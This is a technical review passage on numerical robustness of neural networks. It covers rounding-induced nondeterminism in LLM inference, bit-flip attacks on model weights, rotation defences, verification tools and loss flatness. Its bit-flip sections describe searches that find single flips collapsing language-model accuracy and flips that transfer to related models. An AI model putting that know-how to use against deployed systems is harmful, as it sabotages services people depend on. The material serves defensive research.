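*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends this approach to image generation. The method starts from pure noise and gradually removes it, using noisy observations of the input to guide the image towards that input. A classifier then labels the result. The proof uses privacy filters, which let each step's contribution depend on earlier results as long as the total stays below a preset limit. An attacker with an episode budget can likewise decide during the episode how much of it to use at each step.

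### Rounding errors in language models

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. At each step it computes a logit for every possible next token. Greedy decoding always chooses the token with the largest logit, so it would produce the same text every time if the arithmetic were exact. But computers round intermediate results, and the rounding errors are a long sequence of small perturbations that aren't aimed at any particular output.

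The size of these errors depends on the number format. BF16, a common 16-bit format, stores 7 binary digits after the leading one, compared with 10 for FP16 and 23 for the 32-bit format FP32. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If 0.0027 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0016 doesn't change it either. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

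The order of addition can change from one request to the next. Thinking Machines Lab traces this mainly to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, September 2025). Graphics processors split long sums among many cores, and may split them differently when the batch is small. Rerunning exactly the same batch gives identical results, but users cannot control how many other people are using the server.

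Yuan and colleagues had offered a different explanation, that the order of addition depends on how the processor schedules its parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because a language model normally generates text without any operation whose order depends on which core finishes first. The experiments of Yuan and colleagues don't distinguish between the explanations because they varied the batch size and the hardware, which can both change the order of addition without any randomness in scheduling.

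Thinking Machines Lab tested its explanation by generating 1,000 greedy completions of one prompt, which produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The lab then rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this method took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work.

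### From a near-tie to a different text

Rounding changes a token only when the two largest logits are close together. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it was 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can store only multiples of 0.125. If the logits were in that range, one rounding step was enough to remove the gap.

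Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured these gaps more systematically in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. They ran each model in BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware, with settings that made repeated runs in either format identical. Across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion weights, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different texts in the two formats. For the smallest model, TinyLlama, the texts differed on 59 of 100 mathematics problems. In 30 of those 59, the two largest logits were exactly tied where the texts diverged. In comparable cases where the texts agreed, the median gap between the two largest logits was about 5.9.

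Du and colleagues estimate that rounding typically shifts a logit by about 0.026. If the shifts are independent and normally distributed, a gap of 0.1 between two logits reverses about three times in 1,000, and a gap of 1 practically never does. The errors that built up in TinyLlama's earlier layers were similar whether or not the token changed, so whether it changed depended more on the gap than on the size of the error.

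After the first flip, the inputs to the two runs differ by a whole token instead of a rounding error. Of the 59 pairs of TinyLlama texts that separated, 24 also differed in length, in one case by 236 tokens. A first flip is more likely in a longer text. If each token had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of flipping, half of all texts would diverge within about 700 tokens, and only about one in 8,000 would stay the same for 9,000 tokens.

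Yuan and colleagues ran four models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, in 12 configurations. The configurations were the combinations of two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviations across configurations for one reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering, and one ordinary model. AIME'24 and MATH500 are sets of 30 and 500 mathematics problems.

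| Model and test | Accuracy (points), BF16 | Accuracy (points), FP32 | Length (tokens), BF16 | Length (tokens), FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | 9.15 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 0.12 | 2,774 | 139 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83 | 0 | 53 | 0 |

The comparison of lengths partly reflects the token limits, which were 32,768 for the reasoning model and 2,048 for the ordinary model. The 9.15-point figure is also less striking given that each AIME'24 problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, yet its accuracy varied by only about one point.

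Accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, as in the image and screenshot tests. Du and colleagues found that switching formats changed whether Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly for 19% of the problems in one mathematics set. On a set of programming problems, the model produced identical text only 26.2% of the time, but its programs had the same test outcome 97.6% of the time.

### Reducing divergence

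Doing all calculations in FP32 removes most of the divergence. In the MATH500 test, the share of the reasoning model's answers that diverged fell from over 90% to 2.2%. But full FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

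Du and colleagues recalculate only the model's final layer in FP32, and only when the two largest logits are less than 0.001 apart. The recalculation happened at about 1% of steps and added less than 4% to the running time. On one type of graphics processor, it increased the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points for the models where it helped. Recalculating only those two logits worked equally well.

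Using FP32 in more layers reduced agreement from 63% to 44%. This doesn't contradict the results of Yuan and colleagues, who used FP32 for every calculation in all the runs they compared. The selective method also stopped helping at batch sizes of eight or more, where errors from the earlier layers dominated, so it is poorly suited to busy servers.

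## Changing weights by noise and by single bits

The rounding errors described in the previous section occur anew in each calculation, but an error in a stored weight affects every later output until someone reloads the model. Deliberately rounding the weights introduces such errors, and radiation, a low supply voltage or an attacker can also cause them by changing individual bits in memory.

To measure a network's tolerance, researchers add increasing amounts of random noise to its weights, store the weights in fewer and fewer bits, or flip their bits one after another. They record when accuracy falls below some level. For language models they often use perplexity instead, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a test text. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.

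### Noise and rounding

For the input (3, 1), the weights of the linear classifier in the first section were 2.41 away from the boundary in weight space. If we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to the two weights and the bias, the label changes with probability Φ(−2.41/τ), which is 0.8% for τ = 1 and 11% for τ = 2. The same formula holds for a large network as long as its score stays roughly linear in the weights. The total size of the noise in such a network can far exceed the distance to the boundary without changing the label, as with random noise on an input.

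Rounding weights, or quantization, behaves much like adding noise to them. A common method divides the range of a layer's weights into equal steps and stores each weight as a whole number of steps. The largest weight is 127 steps from zero with 8 bits and 7 steps with 4 bits, so the 4-bit steps are about 18 times as large. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, rounded a network with 109,700 parameters (weights and biases) that recognises handwritten digits. Going from 8 bits to 4 made the rounding errors about 18 times as large but lowered accuracy only from 97.53% to 97.03%.

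Training can make a network more tolerant of noise in its weights. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) studies two methods that favour weights where the loss has low curvature. One adds random noise to the weights during training, and the other trains the network to withstand an estimate of the most harmful small change to them. The worst-case method found noise-tolerant weights, but its gradients vanished when the perturbations were large. Varying the perturbation size during training reduced this problem and improved both methods. The paper also applies them to simulated analogue hardware, where stored weights are inherently noisy.

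### The size of one flip

Flipping a single bit of an FP32 weight can change it by almost nothing or by an enormous amount. FP32 has one sign bit, 8 exponent bits that set the power of two, and 23 mantissa bits that set the digits. The table shows three flips of a weight of 0.078125, which is 1.25 × 2⁻⁴. The last row comes from Zhang and colleagues.

| Bit flipped | New value | Size of the change |
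|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.0781250075 | 0.0000000075 |
| Sign bit | −0.078125 | 0.156 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.25 × 2¹²⁴, or about 2.7 × 10³⁷ | about 2.7 × 10³⁷ |

These changes flip the same number of bits, but their Euclidean sizes differ by more than 45 orders of magnitude. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar but mistaken example, in which flipping the highest exponent bit turns 1.5 into about 3.1 × 10³⁸. The flip turns 1.5 into "not a number" because it sets all the exponent bits to one, a pattern the format reserves for infinity and invalid results.

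Whole-number formats limit the damage a bit flip can do. In the usual 8-bit format, INT8, the top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32 and so on down to 1, so a single flip moves a weight by at most 128 steps. If we store the linear classifier's weights 3 and 4 and its bias −5 in this format, they become 76, 102 and −127 steps of about 0.039, and the score of (3, 1) is 7.99.

Flipping the three lowest bits of each number, nine flips in all, moves the weights and bias by only 0.28 in total and lowers the score to 7.87. Flipping only the top bit of the first weight changes its stored integer from 76 to −52, which moves the weight by 5.04 and lowers the score to −7.13. This is the only one of the 24 single flips that changes the label. Flipping the top bit of the second weight moves that weight just as far, but leaves the score at 2.95 because the weight multiplies an input of 1 instead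 of 3. The effect of a flip therefore depends on which bit changes and on the value that the weight multiplies.

### Searching for a damaging flip

In 2019, Rakin, He and Fan introduced a search for damaging bit flips in image classifiers. It uses the gradient of the loss to estimate the damage from each flip, tries the flips with the highest estimates, keeps the most damaging and repeats. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) report in *SBFA* that such searches could drastically reduce a classifier's accuracy with as few as three flips. The number of flips a successful search uses is an upper bound on the minimum number needed, just as the size of a successful input attack is an upper bound on r.

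Guo and colleagues looked for a single bit flip that would ruin a language model while keeping the changed weight within the range of its layer's other weights. This rules out the huge values that exponent flips often produce. In a layer whose weights lie between −1 and 1, for example, they could flip the sign of 0.5 to get −0.5, but not its top exponent bit, which in FP16 would give 32,768.

They tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and on a two-way sentiment test. With the weights in BF16, flipping one bit was enough to reduce accuracy to zero in all 14 combinations of model and test. Qwen3-14B fell from 77% to zero on MMLU, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it no longer produced usable answers. When the search could change only INT8 weights, one flip brought accuracy below the guessing level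 in 11 of the 14 cases.

These are the best results of three runs, each measured on 100 examples that also helped to choose the flip. Selection alone is unlikely to explain a fall to zero. For the two models tested further, flips chosen on MMLU also reduced accuracy to zero on the sentiment test and on mathematics problems. On ARC-Easy, another set of questions, the two models' accuracies fell only to 32% and 41%, from 79% and 83%.

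Euclidean distance poorly predicts this collapse. Suppose all of a model's 14 billion weights lie between −1 and 1. Rounding them to 8 bits with the same step size for every weight typically moves the weight vector a distance of about 270, whereas flipping one bit moves it by at most 2 if the changed weight stays in that range. Yet Qwen3-14B scored 79% on MMLU after rounding to INT8, against 77% in BF16. Rounding errors point in no particular direction, while the search looks for a weight to which the output is extremely sensitive.

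### Flips that carry over to related models

If flipping a bit damages a language model, flipping the same bit can still cause damage after further training. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, used five search methods to choose 64 bits each in three language models. They flipped the bits one at a time, restoring the weights after each test. They then flipped bits at the same positions in vision-language models built from those language models, without searching again.

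Flipping any one of the 64 bits that AttentionBreaker chose in Llama-2-7B cut the accuracy of the three related vision-language models by at least half. In Llama-2-7B itself, only one of the 64 flips cut accuracy that much, although 61 raised perplexity above 1,000. The multiple-choice test probably understates the damage, because the model scored only 47.1% before the flips. Even a fall to the 25% expected from guessing would be a relative loss of 47%, which is less than half.

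The results varied greatly between methods and models. One method that used no data selected 64 bits in Llama-2-7B, each of which lowered the model's accuracy by less than 10% when flipped. The bits AttentionBreaker selected in Gemma-2-2B were similarly harmless, but the 2019 search still found 3 bits that cut that model's accuracy by at least half. In the related vision-language models, 5 or 6 of the 64 bits it selected did the same. The number of bits that a search ranks as important therefore doesn't show how many are critical.

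Accuracy also misses some changes in behaviour. For at least 14 of the 64 bits that the 2019 search chose in Llama-2-7B, the model gave the same output to more than half of the questions, while its accuracy fell by less than 10%.

### Flips at random

Random bit flips are usually harmless but can do severe damage. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) stored the main weight matrices of OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights, in INT8 and flipped each bit with a probability of 0.0003. Perplexity stayed near its normal value of about 25 in most trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of the 500 trials (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst one.

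The matrices hold about 680 million bits, so each trial flipped roughly 200,000 of them at once. Liu and Chen then examined some of the catastrophic trials and found individual flips that caused a collapse on their own. One of these flips raised the perplexity from 25 to 2,480.

If every catastrophic trial came from flipping at least one of K critical bits, the failure rate would be 1 − (1 − 0.0003)^K. Setting this to 5.2% gives K ≈ 180. About one in 4 million random single-bit flips would then be catastrophic, but someone who knew the location of a critical bit could cause a collapse with one flip. The estimate is rough because it assumes that combinations of individually harmless flips never cause a collapse.

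The failure rate and the median are more informative than the mean, which a single extreme trial can badly distort. The worst OPT-125M trial alone raises the mean perplexity of all 500 trials by about 13, or half the normal value, although perplexity barely changed in most trials. Small experiments can also miss the failures. With a 5.2% failure rate, a set of ten trials would include no failures 59% of the time.

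Liu and Chen ran 1,000 trials on each of four larger models at the same flip probability. The last column gives the highest perplexity when they protected the model by rotation, a defence explained below.

| Model | Flips per trial | Trials above 100 | Highest perplexity | Highest with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 2 | 226 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 | 12.2 |
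| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | 32,500 | 8.4 |

The last two models received almost the same number of flips, but one failed 34 times as often as the other. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 3,000 trials, so the rates for the other three models are very uncertain.

### Spreading the risk by rotation

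The critical flips that Liu and Chen traced in OPT-125M all affected weights that multiply the same coordinate of a layer's input. This coordinate reached about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. An error in a weight is multiplied by the input value, so the same flip did about 30 times as much immediate damage there as it would have elsewhere. Verified critical flips in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B also involved the coordinate with the largest peak value in their layers.

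The proposed defence spreads these large values over many coordinates. A layer multiplies its inputs X by its weights W. If Q is an orthogonal matrix, one that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, then

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW).

The model can therefore store QᵀW and rotate its inputs as it runs. In two dimensions, a 45-degree rotation turns the input (6, 0) into (4.24, 4.24). A rotation that spreads a value of 6 evenly over 512 coordinates puts about 0.27 in each. An error in one stored weight is then multiplied by a much smaller share of the large value.

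In exact arithmetic this reparametrisation does not change the function the network computes. The number of bit flips a model tolerates therefore depends on how its weights are stored as well as on that function.

None of the rotated models failed in the random trials. For the three models that had failed only once or twice without protection, this is weak evidence that rotation lowered the failure rate, since zero failures in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The highest perplexities were much lower with rotation, which is better evidence that it helped.

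Rotation also helped against chosen flips. A gradient search raised the perplexity of eight unprotected models above 100 within 2 to 18 flips. With rotation, OPT-125M crossed that threshold at the 79th flip and Qwen2.5-0.5B at the 99th, while the other six models stayed below it for all 100 flips. Fewer flips could still be harmful, because the search can miss the most damaging ones. It needed at least two flips on every unprotected model, although Liu and Chen had verified a single catastrophic flip in three of them.

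QuaRot, an existing rotation method designed for quantization, did about as well as the new method against random flips. In the search, the two did about equally well on five of the eight models, and the new method did better on the three smallest. The new method added 5.2% to 14.1% to the time needed to process a prompt and 0.5% to 9.8% to the time needed to generate a token. It protects only the main weight matrices, so faults elsewhere, such as in the scale factors that convert whole numbers back into weights, could still cause large errors.

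### Certified radii for weights

A certified radius for weight changes works in the same way as one for input changes. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) prove that any weight change that alters the predicted class has a size of at least

γ / (√2 × L),

where γ is the margin and L is a Lipschitz constant of the logits with respect to the weights. The factor √2 allows for one logit falling while another rises. The bound covers changes to many layers at once.

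They also derive the smallest change to a single layer's weights that changes its output by a given vector v. If the layer's input is z, this weight change is the matrix vzᵀ/‖z‖², which has size ‖v‖/‖z‖ and gives v when multiplied by z. A layer with a large input therefore needs only a small weight change, which fits the pattern of the critical flips in OPT-125M.

In the last layer, the smallest weight change that changes the class lowers the top logit by γ/2 and raises the runner-up by γ/2. Its size is γ/(√2‖z‖), which equals the general bound because L = ‖z‖ for this layer. For earlier layers, the formula requires the rest of the network to be invertible near the current point. It also gives the minimum only for one prescribed set of new logits, and another set that changes the class might need a smaller weight change.

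Evans and Tanner checked the general bound on one CIFAR-10 image by setting a growing share of a ResNet-18 network's weights to zero (pruning). They had deliberately trained this network to change some answers after pruning. The margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, so the radius was about 0.0032. Pruning 10% of the weights moved them by 0.0020, within the radius, and the class did not change. It changed only at 17%, when the weights had moved by 0.091, about 29 times the radius.

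The radius in this test isn't strictly proven, because Evans and Tanner estimated L from the slope at particular weights, and the slope might be steeper elsewhere within the radius.

### Proofs against bit flips

A Euclidean radius is of little use against bit flips in floating-point weights, because flipping one exponent bit can change a weight by far more than the radius. Zhang and colleagues built BFAVerifier for quantized networks. It instead tries to prove that flipping up to n bits in any one parameter cannot change the label of any input in a given region.

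BFAVerifier replaces the parameter with a range that contains every value the flips can produce, then computes bounds layer by layer. In a 4-bit format, −1 is stored as 1111, and one flip can turn it into 7, −2, −3 or −5. A single range from −5 to 7 would include many values that no flip produces, so the tool treats positive and negative values separately and splits the ranges further if a proof fails. An exact solver handles the remaining cases. For 8-bit networks, the range method took 14.8 hours on graphics processors, compared with 488.2 hours for checking every flip separately.

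On networks for handwritten digits, the range method proved about 99% of the sampled 8-bit parameters safe against one bit flip when the image stayed fixed. The share was about 95% with four flips per parameter and the largest image changes tested.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether whole networks were safe, using small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. They chose 55 pairings of a network with a safety property that it provably met without flips. Allowing up to one, two or four flips in one parameter gave 165 tasks. BFAVerifier proved only 14 of these, found a damaging flip in 133 and ran out of time on 18, even though the range method had proved between 98.0% and 99.9% of the individual parameters safe.

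Each of these networks has about 13,000 parameters, so even if only 0.1% lack a safety proof, that is about 13 parameters, and an attacker needs only one that is unsafe. The share of safe parameters is a better guide to the risk from random faults than to the risk from an attack. The proofs can also reduce the overhead of protection, because engineers need to guard only the parameters that the tool could not prove safe.

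Exact verification becomes harder when weights in successive layers can change together, because the output then contains products of unknown weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies the worst-case difficulty of this problem when each stored weight can take any value in an interval. It also covers shared weights, as in convolutional layers, where a fault in one stored weight changes every calculation that uses it.

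*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that adding random noise to the weights, at a level of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), doesn't make exact verification easy in general. The proof includes a bound on how far the outputs of its specially built networks can change. The bound is the sum of each parameter's change multiplied by a fixed influence between 0 and 2. Unlike a Euclidean radius, such a bound can allow larger changes to parameters with little influence.

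### Weight changes that reduce input robustness

A weight change can move the decision boundary closer to some test inputs without changing the label of any test input. In the linear example, changing the bias from −5 to −6.9 leaves the labels of (3, 1) and (1, 1) unchanged. But the distance from (1, 1) to the boundary falls from 0.4 to 0.02, so a much smaller input perturbation now changes its label.

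Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, studied small weight changes that leave accuracy almost the same but sharply reduce robustness to input perturbations. They score an attack by multiplying the fraction of accuracy that remains by the fraction of robustness that is lost. An attack that keeps 99% of a network's accuracy and removes 90% of its robustness scores 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 0.89.

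Under certain conditions, a sufficiently deep network provably has a weight change that keeps its accuracy exactly the same but lowers its robustness below any chosen level. The size of this change is usually measured in ℓ∞, so a small change may not be small in Euclidean distance if the network has many weights.

Yu and colleagues also report using training to find such weights for two CIFAR-10 networks. Because a network's output varies continuously with its weights, all weights close enough to these have the same defect, so slight noise or rounding may not remove it. A test of ordinary accuracy would miss the defect, but an attack on the inputs could reveal it. Any certified radius calculated for the old weights would need recalculating.

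## Flatness of the loss and its link to robustness

The experiments in the previous section measured how many weight changes particular networks could tolerate. When the changes are small and the loss is smooth, the curvature of the loss around the trained weights predicts this tolerance. A model is flat if its loss rises slowly as the weights move away from their trained values, and sharp if its loss rises quickly. Whether flat models also resist small changes to their inputs, as many researchers have hoped, is much harder to establish. One recent proof of a version of this claim contains an error.

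### Curvature and the number of steps

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. If g is the gradient, a small weight change e gives

loss(w + e) ≈ loss(w) + g·e + ½eᵀHe.

At a minimum of the loss, g is zero and only the last term matters. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature in its direction. If N steps of size s all follow the sharpest direction, which has the largest eigenvalue λmax, they add up to a single change of length Ns. The loss then rises by

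½N²s²λmax.

A random step in a network with p weights has, on average, a share 1/p of its squared length along each eigenvector. The average of eᵀHe is therefore s² times the mean eigenvalue, tr(H)/p, where the trace tr(H) is the sum of the eigenvalues. The interactions between different steps average out to zero because their directions are independent. After N random steps, the average rise is

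½Ns² × tr(H)/p.

Suppose that λmax = 100, tr(H) = 1,000, p is 10 million and s = 0.01, and that the output counts as changed once the loss has risen by 0.1. Four aimed steps raise the loss by 0.08, and five raise it by 0.125, which is past the limit. Each random step adds about five billionths on average, so it takes about 20 million random steps to reach the limit.

By then the random walk is about 45 from its starting point, roughly 1,000 times as far as the aimed path has to go. Each weight has moved by about 0.014. If the weights are typically around 0.02, this is a large change, and the quadratic approximation may have failed long before. The rise also varies between walks. If ten eigenvalues of 100 each make up the whole trace, the standard deviation of the rise is 45% of its average.

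The table lists the common measures of flatness, with their values in this example. For all of them, a lower value means a flatter model.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | λmax | 100 |
| Trace | tr(H) | 1,000 |
| Worst-case rise | Largest rise in loss for any weight change of size up to γ, about ½γ²λmax at a minimum | 0.125 for γ = 0.05 |
| Average rise under noise | Mean rise for a random weight change of size γ, about ½γ² × tr(H)/p at a minimum | 0.000000125 for γ = 0.05 |
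| Relative flatness, or relative sharpness | For one layer, the squared length of its weights times the trace of its part of H | Depends on the layer |

Away from a minimum, the trace can miss curvature because some eigenvalues may be negative and cancel positive ones. Curvatures of 100 and −100, for example, add up to zero. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, avoid this cancellation by taking the root mean square of the Hessian's diagonal entries, which are the second derivatives with respect to single weights. But the diagonal can miss curvature too. A term 100w₁w₂ makes the loss curve upwards when the two weights grow together and downwards when one grows as the other shrinks, yet it adds nothing to either diagonal entry.

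### The rescaling objection

In 2017, Laurent Dinh and co-authors pointed out that the sharpness of a ReLU network can change while the function it computes stays the same. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers on unchanged, so multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number does not change the output.

A network with two weights that outputs b × ReLU(ax) shows the problem. Its only training example has input 1 and target 1, and its loss is half the squared error. With a = b = 1, the loss is zero and λmax is 2. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, the loss and every output are the same, but λmax is about 100. With steps of size 0.01 aimed at increasing the loss, raising it by 0.1 takes about 30 steps in the first version and five in the second. The weights can also move gradually from the first version to the second without changing any output,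 a simple case of the long paths covered in the next section.

The difference in the number of steps is real. The second version is more fragile to weight errors of a fixed size, just as Liu and Chen found that rotating a layer's weights changed how many bit flips it tolerated. But the two versions have the same accuracy and the same distance to the boundary at every input, so an unadjusted Hessian measure can't determine how well a network generalises or how robust it is to changed inputs.

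The effect is as easy to produce in a full-sized network. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, rescaled the weights of an image classifier without affecting its robustness. Scaling them up lowered the largest eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505, and scaling them down raised it to 7,936. Both changes are close to the factor of four expected from doubling or halving the weights, since curvature is measured per squared unit of weight.

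Most replies to the objection measure weight changes relative to the size of the weights. Stutz and colleagues limit the change in each layer to a fixed fraction of the length of that layer's weight vector. In the two-weight network, raising both weights by 10% gives an output of 1.21 in either version. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and co-authors proposed in 2021, allows larger weights to change by more. Relative flatness, the subject of *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020), is a layer's curvature multiplied by the squared length of its weight vector. For the weight b, this product is 1² × 1² = 1 in the first version and 0.1² × 10² = 1 in the second.

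Each correction deals with particular ways of rewriting a network. Pittorino and co-authors (2022) went further and removed known symmetries before comparing networks. But an adjusted measure can still depend somewhat on how the network is written. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) warns that a widely used formula for relative flatness can change substantially with the network's confidence or scaling, even when the final classifier stays the same. A rise in this measure during training therefore doesn't show that flatness caused the network to generalise.

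The right way to measure weight changes depends on what causes them. Rounding usually takes larger steps in layers with larger weights, so a relative measure suits it better. Electrical noise of a fixed size requires an absolute measure.

### Training for flatness

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains a network to have a low loss throughout a ball around its weights. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, write its aim as

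min over w of [ max over ‖e‖ ≤ γ of loss(w + e) ].

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) has the same form as adversarial training, but perturbs the weights instead of the images. Finding the exact perturbation that maximizes the loss would take too long at every update, so SAM usually takes a single step of length γ along the gradient. It then computes a second gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights, so each update needs about twice the usual computation.

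Suppose the training loss has two valleys. One has a loss of 0 at the bottom and a curvature of 100, and the other has a loss of 0.01 and a curvature of 1. Ordinary training favors the first because its loss is lower. Within a radius of γ = 0.05, however, the worst loss is 0.125 in the first valley and 0.011 in the second, so SAM favors the second. Because this radius is fixed, the rescaling objection applies to SAM, and adaptive sharpness began as a way to avoid it.

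The evidence that flatness improves generalisation is mixed. *FAM* (2023) cites a large comparison in which every flatness-based measure correlated highly with model performance. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, cite later work in which sharpness often reflected the training settings more than how well models generalised. They report that SAM can make networks more robust to attacks on their inputs, even when trained without attacked images.

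### How a weight change can mimic an input change

We can expect some connection between weight changes and input changes because both can have the same effect on a layer's output. If the first layer multiplies the input x by the weights W, an input change e alters the result by We. Evans and Tanner's formula for a single layer gives ‖We‖/‖x‖ as the size of a weight change with exactly the same effect.

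In the linear example, the nearest boundary point to (3, 1) is (2.04, −0.28). Moving the input there lowers the score from 8 to 0, as does changing the weights from (3, 4) to (0.6, 3.2) with the input fixed. If the loss on this input stayed low for every weight change of size 2.53 or less, it would also stay low for every input change of size 1.6 or less.

However, flatness measures normally use the average loss over many inputs. The new weights (0.6, 3.2) also change the label of (1, 1), which an attack on (3, 1) does not affect. An attacker can choose a different perturbation for every image, and a single weight change may not reproduce all of them.

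Yoo and Yoon prove a more general correspondence. For every input in a dataset and every input change up to size γ, some weight change produces the same output. The size of this weight change is at most γ times the ratio of the fastest rate at which the output responds to the input to the slowest rate at which it responds to the weights. If some outputs hardly respond to the weights, this ratio is huge and the bound is of little use. They also prove a matching theorem, in which an input change reproduces the effect of a weight change.

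They conclude that stability in either space implies stability in the other. The inference from inputs to weights is safer. A single weight change corresponds to a different input change for each image, and if the loss is low for all of those input changes, the average loss after the weight change must also be low. The inference from weights to inputs requires a low loss on every image, which a low average does not guarantee. With 10,000 images and an average loss below 0.001, one image could still have a loss of nearly 10.

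The safer direction also fits their results on data augmentation, which adds altered copies of images to the training data. They prove that altered copies filling a small ball around each original lead to flatter minima. In their tests, methods that produced many images close to the originals, such as AugMix, tended to improve robustness consistently.

The same mimicry works at later layers, where it involves changes to the features, the numbers a layer receives from earlier layers. *FAM* describes a theory that divides a network's generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance, into two parts. One depends on how well the training data represent their source. The other, feature robustness, depends on how much the loss changes when the features change slightly.

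### Adversarially trained networks

Stutz and colleagues looked for a link between flatness and robustness in networks trained against attacks. They measured flatness in the robust loss, which is the loss on images an attacker has already perturbed, and noted that flatness in the ordinary loss could not be expected to track robustness. They trained all their own networks on CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel.

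For the average case, they made ten random weight changes, each up to half the length of a layer's weights. For the worst case, they searched for the most harmful weight change of up to 0.075% of that length, separately for each batch of images. The table shows how much these changes raised the robust loss for six training methods, along with the share of test images that the network misclassified under AutoAttack.

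| Training method | Errors under attack | Errors with early stopping | Average-case rise | Worst-case rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 62.8% | 54.6% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| SiLU, a smooth substitute for ReLU | 60.0% | 53.7% | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Entropy-SGD, which favours flat minima | 58.6% | 56.9% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 54.3% | 53.6% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
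| AutoAugment, which alters the training images | 54.0% | 53.5% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 48.9% | 0.32 | 1.20 |

In every row, the chosen weight changes did more damage than the random ones, which were up to 667 times as large. Weight space thus has the same gap between random and worst-case changes as input space.

Across all the networks, the average-case rise correlated strongly with robust loss, with a Pearson correlation of 0.85 and a Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, of 0.87. The worst-case rise correlated less strongly, with a Pearson correlation of 0.54. Stutz and colleagues caution that the worst-case measure is more sensitive to the chosen radius and so harder to compare between methods.

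Much of the correlation between flatness and robustness probably reflects overfitting. Late in adversarial training, networks often become more robust on the training images but less robust on new ones, and their loss becomes sharper. Early stopping, which keeps the version from before this decline, removes most of the differences in robustness between the methods. Stutz and colleagues divided the methods into groups with good, average and poor robustness. Without early stopping, the good and poor groups had average error rates of 54.3% and 61.0%. With it, the rates were 53.6% and 54.4%. Flatness may therefore be a better sign of when to stop training than of how robust a method can make a network.

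These results remain the clearest measurements of what adversarial weight perturbation does, but they are dated. The plain network classified only 37.2% of attacked images correctly, about half the best figure on RobustBench today. Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu et al. introduced in 2020, first perturbs the images to raise the loss and then perturbs the weights to raise it further. It then updates the original weights to reduce the loss with both perturbations applied.

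Adversarial weight perturbation lowered the error rate by 8.5 percentage points when training ran to the end, but by only one point when both methods used early stopping. It did not prevent overfitting when the weight perturbations were too small. AutoAugment, which never perturbs the weights, produced a much smaller worst-case rise in loss and nearly the same robustness.

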